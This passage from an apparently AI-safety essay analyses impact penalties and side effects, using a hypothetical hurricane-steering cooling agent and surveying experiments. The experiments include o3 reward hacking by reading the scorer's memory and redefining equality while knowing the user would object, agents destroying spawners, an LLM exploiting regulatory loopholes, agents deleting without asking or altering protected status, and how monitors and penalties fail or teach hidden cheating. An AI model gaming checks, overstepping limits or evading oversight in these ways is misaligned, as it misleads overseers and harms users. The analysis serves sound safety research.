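Agents without a penalty had no lasting effect on the yellow patterns, since sampling error alone accounts for their yellow score of about 0.1. At a penalty of 0.5, the agents destroyed the patterns. This happened because the penalty measured change from the starting board, so agents lost points for new yellow cells that a spawner had made and did better by suppressing them. Yudkowsky had imagined an agent that builds a weather-control system to keep its own penalty low, and these agents did something similar on a 26-by-26 grid.

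The destruction seems more likely to have been a habit built up in training than a deliberate plan, because the network had four layers and no memory. The first of the three kinds of evidence for a plan is present, since the destruction happened where it helped. The second is a change of behaviour when the payoff changes. For this, Wainwright and Eckersley only compared agents trained separately with and without the penalty, which can't distinguish a plan from a habit. The third is a representation of the spawners' future output inside the network, and nobody reported looking for one.

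The results for the unpenalized agents also roughly fit the prediction that training mostly produces neglect. Early in training, their damage to green patterns fell by 30–50% as they learned to focus on their goals and moved around less aimlessly. After that, they kept getting better at the task but became no safer.

*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested attainable utility preservation in the same game, using a single auxiliary goal with no particular meaning. The agent first wandered at random for 100,000 steps while a network learned to compress its view of the board into one number. The auxiliary goal was to make that number large. The agent spent the next million steps learning how well it could pursue this goal, and then trained on the real task with a penalty for changing that ability.

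On levels with spawners, the attainable-utility agent earned 111% of the reward of an unpenalized agent and did 39% of the damage. An agent penalized for every changed cell usually earned no reward on those levels. The attainable-utility agent did less well on some levels without spawners. It prevented only a quarter of the damage on the removal task, and on crowded creation levels it did 63% of the unpenalized agent's damage and earned less reward. Larger penalty weights made it stop moving, and using more than two auxiliary goals made the results worse, although earlier results in gridworlds had suggested the opposite.

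Turner and colleagues suspect that a random goal works because destroying a pattern makes most goals harder to achieve. It may also have worked despite the spawners because a learned estimate of attainable utility averages over many possible futures, so one random arrangement of yellow cells is worth about as much as another. If so, that is encouraging for penalties in chaotic worlds. However, spawners introduce randomness rather than chaos, and the researchers tested the agents on the same levels they had trained on.

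Agents had nothing to gain from killing green patterns in either experiment, so the experiments test incidental damage and any new incentives the penalty itself creates. Wainwright and Eckersley expected clever agents to use the game's dynamics to finish their tasks faster, but their own agents got stuck in loops when they met an obstacle.

### Penalizing a list of actions

Engineers who train language-model agents tend to penalize particular actions and seldom measure overall impact. In the *RLVP* experiments, Li and Shi added a small program to the training environment to check each action against a list of rules. When an action breaks a rule, the program lowers the reward for that action alone. It gives a small credit when the agent does what a rule requires, such as checking a precondition first. The agent still earns the ordinary reward for finishing the task.

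The paper's most realistic test used TerminalBench, where an agent types commands into a real but isolated computer system. The rules flagged destructive commands, such as wiping a directory or dropping a database.

| Five training runs each, 4-billion-parameter model | Outcome reward only | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Violations per episode | 3.71 | 0.66 |
| Tasks solved | 12.2% | 9.7% |
| Productive actions per episode | about 4 | about 13 |

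The penalty cut violations from almost one per productive action to about one per twenty, so the agents didn't become safe by doing less. Task success was around 10% with or without the penalty, and any difference was within the noise. That rate is too low to show how much the penalty would reduce the success of an agent that was good at the task. In Li and Shi's simpler simulated tasks, success stayed high while violations fell to nearly zero.

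Training can also produce the inaction problem, in which an agent avoids errors by not acting. When a theorem prover was trained only by penalizing failed proof steps, its success rate fell to about zero in all three runs, because a prover that attempts nothing makes no errors. Adding a credit for progress rescued one run out of three. In an airline customer-service task, an agent trained with general rules about checking before acting learned to avoid the risky calls that customers needed.

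In another test, the model judged its own compliance in place of the rule-checking program. The judge caught every violation that the rules caught, and about 6% of its accusations were false. Yet training on its judgments left 0.94 violations per episode, compared with 0.38 for training on the rules, and the agent solved no tasks. Li and Shi argue that using a learned judge just moves the gaming into the judge. Their results fit equally well with another explanation they offer, that the false accusations made the signal too imprecise to learn from.

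The table counts only violations of listed rules, so an agent that stopped deleting directories but started doing some unlisted kind of damage would look just as good as one that simply stopped.

### Patching rules against a model in training

Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, come closest to testing Yudkowsky's argument about nearest unblocked strategies. They built 72 simulated rule systems, 32 of them by taking a real regulation and removing the amendments that regulators had later added to close loopholes. A language model read the rules and the scoring scheme and wrote a plan. A second model worked out the plan's actions and their consequences, then scored the result. Whenever a plan exploited a loophole, the system added a patch that banned that exploit, and training continued. Plans that broke a patch received no reward.

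The trained model rediscovered loopholes corresponding to 61% of the real amendments. The same model without training found 43%, trying again each time with its own growing list of patches in view. In systems where the researchers had planted the loopholes, the best untrained search did as well as the trained model or better.

Heavier penalties hardly helped. When Liu and colleagues multiplied the negative terms in the scoring scheme by up to 20, the model took longer to find its first loophole but still found most of them. Raising the weight didn't help in the ten-coast example either, where the penalty was the same for an aimed storm as for a stray one.

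When training ran for 100 rounds instead of 10, scores levelled off early while the number of different loopholes kept rising. In simulations of drug patents and credit cards, later plans used the same underlying trick, reworded to comply with the patches, much like Yudkowsky's X′, the near copy of a forbidden plan.

Some of this is due to the design. The reward was higher for plans that beat the best score so far, so training pushed the model to keep looking for something new. The rules and their consequences existed only in text, and a language model decided whether each loophole matched a real one. (It agreed with human reviewers on 93 of 100 pairs.)

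It is also unclear how much the model understood. One plan for cheap air travel recommends buying a ticket to a further destination, getting off at the connection, bringing only carry-on luggage and not linking frequent-flyer accounts. The advice about accounts makes little sense except as a way to avoid being caught. But when Liu and colleagues asked the model to review its own loopholes, it called only 37% of them exploitative, and it couldn't reliably tell which of two plans would score higher. The model may therefore have planned some of the loopholes and produced others only because training rewarded the wording.

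### Models that know the user would object

The clearest case of knowing exploitation comes from software tests. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes how OpenAI's o3 behaved on programming and research tasks set by METR, an independent evaluator. In one task, o3 had to write fast numerical code. Its code instead searched the scoring program's memory for the correct answer, switched off the step that made the timer accurate, and returned the answer. In another task, o3 redefined "equals" so that any answer matched the correct one.

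Code like this isn't written by accident. Its comments explained what each trick was for, and when METR asked o3 whether the plan fitted the user's intention, it answered no ten times out of ten. OpenAI ran METR's detector over 2,752 earlier queries, and in the cases it rated most suspicious, METR found that o3's private reasoning about the cheat was much like its visible output. On some other tasks, though, o3 consistently said that its shortcuts were what the user wanted.

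The evidence on changing payoffs is more mixed. o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs on one set of tasks and more than 43 times as often on another, where it could read the whole scoring program. This pattern fits an agent that cheats when it can see how, but METR notes that the second set was also harder and used different supporting software, so the visible scoring program may not fully explain the difference.

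Instructions made little difference. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), an overview from a research institute that warns of AI risk, reprints METR's figures for one task. o3 cheated in 16 of 20 runs with the original prompt and in 19 of 20 when the prompt asked it to use only methods the designer had probably intended. The increase could easily be chance, but the request didn't help. The model cheated in 14 of 20 runs when the prompt presented the work as helping scientists with research that had real consequences.

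METR points out that a model receives no reward for its score in an evaluation, so o3 must have learned to cheat when its scores did count. In one group of tasks, o3 often assumed that the answers to a programming contest were stored somewhere it could reach and wrote code to read them, when there were no answers there. It seems to have acted out of habit, like the maze-running model that picked up the key after researchers had removed the door. But it may also have believed the answers were there, in which case the attempt to cheat was deliberate and failed.

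*ImpossibleBench* (2025) reduces doubt about what counts as cheating by using programming tasks that are impossible to solve honestly, so a model can pass only by exploiting the tests. Frontier models often passed, and stronger models generally passed more often. A pass is strong evidence that the model's behavior was directed at passing the tests, because an honest attempt would never pass. It is weaker evidence of the model's reasons, since a model might alter a test because it sincerely believed the test was wrong.

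*Propensity Inference* (2026) varied the payoff more broadly, across 253 pairings of a model with an environment. It changed one feature of the situation at a time and recorded how often models took unauthorized actions. When giving a model a goal, or putting its goal in conflict with its instructions, had a large effect, the effect was in the expected direction 92% of the time, which looks purposeful. Threats, and telling the model whether anyone would read its reasoning, had less consistent effects. The weakest and least consistent effects came from changing the oversight of the action and how well the action would work, though a careful schemer should care a great deal about both. Steering a hurricane would depend almost entirely on calculating consequences, which these models seem to have done little of while pursuing their goals.

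o3 is now an old model. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises a later study of the strongest internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concludes that agents inside these companies plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a small group of agents running without human knowledge. That is a statement about plausibility, and it concerns computers and not physical systems, but it gives no sign that the problem disappeared after 2025. METR also warns that penalizing a model whenever a monitor catches it cheating, or reasoning about cheating, may teach it to hide the cheating instead of stopping.

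### Careless models

Language models also cause a good deal of damage that serves no purpose. *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) describes a simulated office in which each tool is labeled as read-only, correctable, or irreversible. The instructions told the models to ask before any irreversible action. In one set of tests, a small open-weight model still made 94 deletions and sent messages without asking. Small models also repeated actions they had already completed, which can leave a customer with two orders.

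Stronger models make the second mistake too. Kovalenko and Redchych cite Li (2026), who found that frontier agents repeated an action in 56–74% of episodes where the first attempt was still going through or the same request had arrived twice. A duplicate payment doesn't help the agent finish its task, so by the first kind of evidence this is carelessness.

Kovalenko and Redchych could train away much of this behavior, but mostly for the tools used in training. Their model learned to ask for confirmation when using those tools. With unfamiliar tools it asked much less often, apparently because it had associated asking with particular tool names rather than with irreversible effects. Adding the effect labels to the tool descriptions helped only slightly.

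Other side effects build up as a model tries to improve its own work. In *LCO*, Wan, Chen and colleagues (2026) repeated an earlier experiment in which a model writes a tweet, gets feedback on how engaging it is, and repeatedly rewrites it without any retraining. With GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, the tweets tended to become more toxic in 76% of runs, compared with about half expected from random drift. The increase was therefore not random, presumably because offensive tweets score well on engagement, but the result doesn't show that GPT-4 was aiming for toxicity.

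Asking the model to list possible risks before it started lowered the figure to 42%. GPT-4 may have been able to foresee the toxicity but not considered it until asked. However, the list also became part of the instructions, so the model may only have been following a new rule. Either way, the reminder helped GPT-4, which might not have thought about the harm, whereas a reminder hardly affected o3, which already knew the user would object. The two models and tasks are too different for this contrast to be more than a hint.

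Wan and colleagues describe such side effects as inadvertent, but one of their examples doesn't look inadvertent. An agent that had to delete a set of tasks tried to change the protected status of one of them so that it could delete it, though it may not have considered why someone had protected the task.

An AI model can learn to exploit a scoring error without foresight, or even without knowing that the error exists. MIRI recounts how OpenAI trained a model using a second model that scored its answers. The scoring model happened to give higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures, so the trained model began to mention them. OpenAI then used the trained model's answers to train further models, several of which mentioned creatures excessively. Each round of training fed the next, which amplified a slight bias.

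### From scoring programs to storms

The table sorts the main results by the three kinds of evidence.

| Behaviour | Does the effect help the score? | Does behaviour follow the payoff? | Does the effect figure in the reasoning? | Best fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damage to green patterns | No | No evidence | No evidence | Incidental |
| Destruction of spawners | Yes | Across separately trained agents | No evidence | Learned exploitation |
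| Loopholes in regulations | Yes | Yes, during training | In some plans | Deliberate or learned |
| o3 copying the answer | Yes | Partly | Yes | Deliberate |
| o3 looking for missing answers | No | No | Yes | Habit or false belief |
| Toxic tweets | Probably | No evidence | No evidence | Unclear |
| Duplicate payments | No | No evidence | No evidence | Incidental |
| Goblins | Yes | No evidence | No evidence | Learned exploitation |

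If redefining "equals" works on the scoring program once, it will work again, and the model gets the result within minutes. The o3 results therefore support the prediction that agents will exploit predictable unmeasured channels, but they provide little evidence about the prediction for true chaos.

o3's willingness might carry over to a cooling agent. To steer a hurricane, the agent would have to be both able and willing to do it. The o3 results concern only willingness, and they are discouraging, because o3 knew that the user would object and went ahead anyway. If a similar agent had a good weather model and noticed that a certain fan pattern would close some factories, knowing that people don't want hurricanes might not stop it. But hurricanes kill people, and a model that readily cheats on a programming test may well refuse to do that. None of these experiments included a harm on that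 scale.

Exploitation through weather would also be harder to catch. METR found many of o3's cheats by looking for impossibly high scores and then reading the code. In the ten-coast example, an agent that cools normally and gets lucky with a stray storm scores 0.99. An agent that aims the storm and succeeds scores 0.97, because the odd fan pattern wastes some cooling. Anyone who searched for the highest scores would find the lucky agent first. They would also have only a fan schedule to inspect, with no suspicious code.

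Carelessness carries over to new settings more easily than deliberate exploitation, because it takes no skill. An agent that pays the same bill twice is unlikely to consider how its exhaust affects the weather. But the comparison works best for harms that a more attentive agent would avoid, such as a delivery robot spreading an infection between hospital wards. Even a very attentive cooling agent couldn't predict where a hurricane it caused by accident would land, so the error rates of office assistants are weak evidence about storms.

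Another of Li and Shi's experiments examined how an agent finds a channel. To change a protected file, the agent first had to read a second file and request access. If it skipped either step, the system reported success but did nothing. The model never tried the right sequence on its own, even with the rule in its prompt, so there was nothing for the reward to reinforce, and methods that relied on reward alone never succeeded. After Li and Shi added one worked example to the training, the agent solved every test case, including ones it hadn't seen. Random exploration is similarly unlikely to produce a fan schedule that steers a storm, but a language model doesn't have to start from random exploration, and the published research on controlling chaos contains many worked examples.

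## Remedies for each case and where they conflict

The penalty has to ignore storms the cooling agent causes by accident so that the agent can work, but it also has to depend on where storms go to stop the agent from steering them. Several of the proposed remedies achieve one of these aims in a way that undermines the other.

### Exempting butterfly effects

In the 2019 exchange with Filan, Krakovna suggested two ways to avoid penalizing butterfly effects. A designer could count them as part of the baseline or measure impact with a weaker world model.

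To make a storm part of the baseline, the designer can copy it into the comparison world. If the agent runs its fans and a hurricane hits the fourth coast, the penalty compares the result with a world in which the agent stayed idle and the hurricane hit the fourth coast anyway. The storm adds nothing to R, while fish killed by waste water still do. Armstrong and Levinstein had used the same construction to let an AI send its operators a message O without a penalty for the contents:

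R = max |P(V | X, O) − P(V | ¬X, O)|

Here X means that the AI is on, ¬X that it is off, and V is a combination of values of the tracked variables. Both probabilities assume the same message. Armstrong and Levinstein called this an "unsafe output channel" because it confines the danger to the message without making the message safe. Similarly, if O is a landfall, an aimed hurricane has an R of 0, so the agent in the ten-coast example prefers it to normal cooling by 0.95 to 0.90.

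The designer could instead use typical weather in the comparison world, where each coast has a 0.1 chance of being hit. The aimed storm would then have an R of 0.7. But this is ordinary forecast comparison, and it needs a model that can predict where the aimed storm will go.

A penalty computed with a weaker world model, as in the ten-coast example, exempts aimed storms as well as stray ones if the agent plans with a better model. It might still deter the agent if the weaker model predicts some of the effect. At a weight of 0.5, aiming stops being worthwhile once R exceeds 0.1, so a model that predicted a seventh of the real shift in the odds would be enough. But this assumes that the agent has only one way to aim. With a million schedules to choose from, it could look for one whose effect the weaker model misses entirely.

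The model also has to be ignorant of the right things. A designer would want it to know nothing about individual storms but a good deal about infections and overloaded power lines, because ignorance of those hides avoidable accidents.

### Limiting the agent's foresight

Krakovna's other suggestion, limiting the agent's own foresight, would make the agent less useful and, as Lindner and colleagues object, worse at avoiding side effects. Suppose the designer caps every forecast at one week. In the toy atmosphere, a push of 0.01 degrees takes thirteen days to have a large effect, so the agent can't plan to cause a storm with a single push. But if each round of infection takes three days, the hospital delivery robot under the same cap would foresee only two rounds and six new cases, out of 2,046 over ten rounds. The cap may not even prevent steering, since an agent that can make frequent and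 powerful corrections needs only a short forecast.

A milder approach limits which outcomes training rewards without changing the agent's forecasts. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes myopic training, in which no update depends on outcomes beyond a fixed horizon, so training gives the agent no incentive to develop elaborate long-term plans. In experiments the paper cites, combining this method with an overseer's approval of each step prevented language-model agents from learning some forms of multi-step reward hacking.

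With a horizon of one week, training in April wouldn't reward the agent for a hurricane in August, however well it could predict one. It also wouldn't reward the hospital robot for preventing an outbreak that takes a month to develop, unless the overseer knew about germs and disapproved of the robot's route. Training could still reward faster effects, since an agent that sent voting reminders the day before an election would see the result within the week.

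### Using the agent's own forecasts

Another way to close the gap is to compute R with the same model the agent uses to plan, as Armstrong and Levinstein intended. In the ten-coast example, this penalizes storms the agent aims but not those it causes by accident.

Armstrong and Levinstein worried that an AI able to modify itself might change the part that makes the forecasts. They weren't fully reassured by the argument that an AI committed to low impact would make sure its future versions were too. The change might be indirect. For example, altering how another part of the AI prepares data for the forecasts could alter R. A cooling agent that averaged its weather data over a whole continent would find no effect on any one coast. They also pointed out that R is not a utility function, and that agents tend to change goals that aren't utility functions if they can.

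In the ten-coast example, the penalty gives the agent a reason to avoid information. At a weight of 0.5, an agent that can't forecast the undisturbed storm cools normally and scores 0.90. If it learned to forecast that storm, its best score would be about 0.87, which it would get by steering the storm back to where it would have gone anyway. Free information never lowers an ordinary agent's expected utility, because the agent can ignore it. But new information never lowers the R of a given action on average, and often raises it. An agent that anticipated this would avoid the weather forecast, and a hospital robot would have a similar reason to avoid learning about germs. So a penalty that prevents deliberate exploitation can encourage the ignorance that leads to accidental harm.

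Many trained agents also have no separate forecast for a designer to use.

### Comparing many simulated runs

A simulator can supply the probabilities instead. Lindner and colleagues proposed comparing the probability of each state given the agent's actions with its probability given the baseline's actions, averaged over all disturbances that don't come from the agent. The impact penalties they knew of in 2021 compared single runs. (The damage score in SafeLife comes close to their proposal, but Wainwright and Eckersley used it to test agents, not to train them.)

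R depends heavily on the number of runs. With one run of each kind, stray storms hit different coasts nine times out of ten, so their average R is 0.9, the same as under expected change. Chance differences between the two sets of landfalls give an R of about 0.17 with 100 runs of each kind and about 0.02 with 10,000. An aimed storm also averages 0.9 with single runs, but its R stays near 0.7 as the number of runs grows. A hundred runs of each kind are therefore enough to tell the two apart, and the method works whether the agent steers by planning or by habit.

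The simulation must let the agent respond to the weather in each run. If it replays one fixed fan schedule against different clouds and aircraft, these disturbances scatter the storm, and R drops to almost nothing even for an agent that steers well by repeated corrections. Lindner and colleagues similarly criticize penalties that forecast an action's delayed effects by assuming that the agent does nothing afterwards. An agent deciding whether to jump could then not take its plans for landing into account. They suggest assuming instead that the agent continues with its current policy.

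The gap returns if the agent has a better simulator than the penalty does.

### Removing the reason to steer

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, take a different approach, which removes the agent's incentive to use a channel and doesn't penalize the effect. They call part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate, such as people's political beliefs. The agent's score for an action a is

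U(a, with Z as it would be under ā)

where Z is the delicate part and ā is a default action. The agent gets no credit for anything it achieves by changing Z. The default can come from a trusted policy and doesn't have to be inaction, which Lindner and colleagues note would probably crash a car on a highway.

In a small test, an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path gives a reward of 1. The short path gives 10, but a person is standing on it, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary optimal agent does this. An agent scored as though the person had stayed on the path takes the long path. When Farquhar and colleagues made one action in ten random, the second agent sometimes knocked the person into the river by accident and then took the short path because it was clear. Its average reward was 1.43.

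For the cooling agent, the designer can treat storm tracks as delicate and use normal cooling as the default. The odd fan pattern then earns nothing for closing factories and still wastes 0.02 of cooling, so it scores 0.88 and the agent prefers normal cooling, which scores 0.90. The designer only has to know how storms behave under normal cooling, not how the fans could steer them, so a crude weather model may be enough. Training on this objective wouldn't reinforce a storm-steering habit either.

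The method is safe only if the delicate part is also *stable*, meaning that actions with no motive to change it are unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues compare this to a puzzle box that opens when someone presses the right spots but survives being used as a mallet. The number of hurricanes seems stable, but the number of infections in a hospital doesn't. In their simulation of a recommendation system, users' preferences weren't stable, because users grew to like whatever the system showed them. Path-specific objectives slowed the change in preferences without much loss of accuracy, but even random recommendations caused some change.

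Path-specific objectives therefore do nothing about incidental effects. They also give an agent no reason to avoid causing a hurricane that it foresees hitting a populated coast. The designer has to draw a causal diagram and decide which variables are delicate, so an agent might still use a drought or fog that the diagram leaves out. Experiments alone generally can't determine effects that run through several time steps, so the designer also needs a simulator or extra assumptions.

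Adding an impact penalty would deal with the foreseen hurricane, but it could bring back the incentive to steer, because the storm would still count in R even though the designer has removed it from u. At a weight of 0.5, an agent that could forecast the undisturbed storm would score about 0.51 for normal cooling, because its fans send the storm elsewhere, and 0.88 for steering the storm back to its original path.

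### Looking inside the agent

In 2019 Filan was most hopeful about using interpretability to detect when a system is deliberately optimizing a part of the world that its designers don't want it to care about. This would directly distinguish deliberate effects from accidental storms, which it wouldn't flag. Filan warned that it might require philosophical progress on what optimization is and what it means for a thought to refer to something.

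By 2026, researchers could find hidden objectives that they had planted themselves. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) describes tests in which small add-ons gave two language models objectives such as promoting a fictional brand of mousse. The researchers found internal features most active in text about the planted objective. Suppressing these features eliminated the behaviour and didn't produce it on control prompts. *PRISM* (2026) trains a separate interpreter to turn a model's activations into a written list of the instructions, prohibitions and subgoals they represent. If this worked on a cooling agent, "bring the storm ashore" might appear as a subgoal.

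Asking a model whether it exploited butterfly effects on purpose is not a reliable way to find out. In *Did you lie?* (2026), an ordinary Llama model with no planted objective answered 22 yes/no questions about its goals and training. It falsely confessed on four of them, including one about having a hidden objective.

Planted objectives may also be easier to find than natural ones. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) warns that results on implanted behaviours can vary greatly with how researchers trained the model, and that it is unclear whether they carry over to behaviours that arise naturally. A plan an agent works out for one particular summer might look different from a permanent, planted objective such as selling mousse.

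A probe can also mislead by doing the planning itself. In the maze experiments, Arghal and colleagues made their probe output every step of the plan at once, because a probe that produced one step at a time could have inferred later steps from earlier ones. This risk is smaller for chaotic systems, since a small probe couldn't calculate weeks of weather. If it could predict a storm's landfall from the agent's activations much better than chance, the network had probably already made the forecast. But an agent might instead run a weather model as a separate program, and then its logs would be a better place to look.

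None of this helps with incidental effects. If a robot doesn't know about germs, its activations contain no outbreak to find.

### Quantilizers

Quantilizers limit exploitation without anyone having to identify the channel. Jessica Taylor introduced them in a paper that MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes. A quantilizer starts with a distribution γ of ordinary actions, such as those a human operator would likely take. It ranks them by expected utility and chooses at random from the top fraction q.

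The actions in that top fraction have a total probability of q under γ. For the quantilizer's probabilities to add up to 1, it must divide each of theirs by q, and all other actions get zero. The quantilizer's probability Q(a) for any action is therefore at most

Q(a) ≤ γ(a)/q

Let c(a) be the expected harm from action a, which can't be negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

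Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ γ(a)c(a)

The quantilizer's expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times the ordinary level. If 1% of ordinary fan schedules bring a hurricane to the industrial coast and q is 10%, the quantilizer brings one there at most 10% of the time. An agent with perfect foresight that always took the best of 100 schedules would bring one there 63% of the time if the hurricane schedules ranked highest. The 10% limit holds however good the agent's forecasts are and whether or not R counts the storm. A storm the agent can't foresee doesn't affect the ranking, so its chance stays at about 1%.

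*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to picking at random from a large heap of apples with one rotten apple. The choice is probably safe even if nobody has inspected the apples, whereas choosing by a faulty standard of quality might lead straight to the rotten one.

The bound applies to a single choice. Suppose the agent decides twenty times whether to run a fan, and an ordinary operator would make each decision by tossing a coin. If the agent takes the better half of the options each time (q at 50%), it can double the probability of its preferred option. Over twenty decisions, this raises the probability of one particular schedule from about one in a million to certainty. Choosing the whole schedule at once avoids this, but an agent that responds to the weather has to keep making decisions. MIRI reports Taylor's finding that quantilizers do badly in repeated games.

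Quantilizers also do badly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility, which could well be the case for an agent that foresees its butterfly effects. Suppose an ordinary schedule changes storms in ways that, on average, kill four people and save four others. With q at 10%, the bound allows forty deaths and doesn't guarantee that the agent saves anyone.

The distribution γ must also be trustworthy, and *Embedded Agency* asks where such a distribution would come from. An obvious candidate is a model trained to imitate careful operators. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) studied the related practice of penalizing a language model during training for drifting from a base model that only predicts text. They proved that if the base model is a Bayesian predictor of a trusted policy, this constraint no longer reliably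 controls an advanced agent. Systems in 2024 were too weak to fail in exactly this way, but a fine-tuning experiment gave the theory some support. If a quantilizer used an imitation as γ, the bound would be relative to the imitation's rate of harm, which could be higher than the operators' own.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* is sceptical of weak optimization in general. It expects the method to reduce performance significantly, because the method restricts an agent's planning everywhere, including where strong optimization would be harmless.

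The table compares the remedies on the hurricane and on the hospital outbreak.

| Remedy | Stray storm | Aimed storm | Accidental outbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storm copied into the baseline | No penalty | No penalty | Penalized if the model includes germs |
| Weaker world model | No penalty | No penalty if the agent's model is better | Penalized if the model includes germs |
| Limited foresight | No penalty | Harder to plan | Harder to avoid |
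| Agent's own forecasts | No penalty | Penalized | No penalty, and a reason not to learn |
| Many simulated runs | Almost no penalty | Penalized if the simulator is good enough | Penalized if the simulator includes germs |
| Path-specific objective | No effect | No reward for aiming | No effect |
| Looking inside the agent | Nothing to find | Perhaps detectable | Nothing to find |
| Quantilizer | About the ordinary rate | At most 1/q times the ordinary rate | At most 1/q times the ordinary rate |

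### Calibrated Collective Oversight

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapted attainable utility preservation to language-model agents. Their method, Calibrated Collective Oversight, replaces the auxiliary goals with a panel of overseers, which can be smaller models or any other way of scoring an action. If gᵢ is the score from overseer i and a₀ is a cautious baseline action, the penalty is

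Δ(s, a) = Σᵢ |gᵢ(s, a) − gᵢ(s, a₀)|

The agent takes the action with the highest U(s, a) − μΔ(s, a). The weight μ rises after a violation and falls after harmless actions, so the violation rate settles near a target the designer chooses.

Overman and Bayati tested the method on MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventure games in which people have labelled unethical actions. The agent was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the overseers were five copies of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, each assigned a different concern, such as harm or honesty. The table gives averages over ten runs of one game.

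| Target | Violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| No oversight | 21.5% | 54.0 |
| 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Always the safest action | 0% | 35.0 |

At the 15% target, the agent committed far fewer violations while earning about the same reward. At 5%, it earned only slightly more than an agent that always played safe.

The games suit this method because an overseer can read an option such as robbing a merchant and recognize the theft. If no overseer can forecast storms, they will score a fan schedule that steers a hurricane the same as normal cooling. With normal cooling as the baseline, Δ is 0, and no value of μ will deter the agent. The weight also rises only when someone reports a violation, and people may not connect the storm with the fans by the time it lands.
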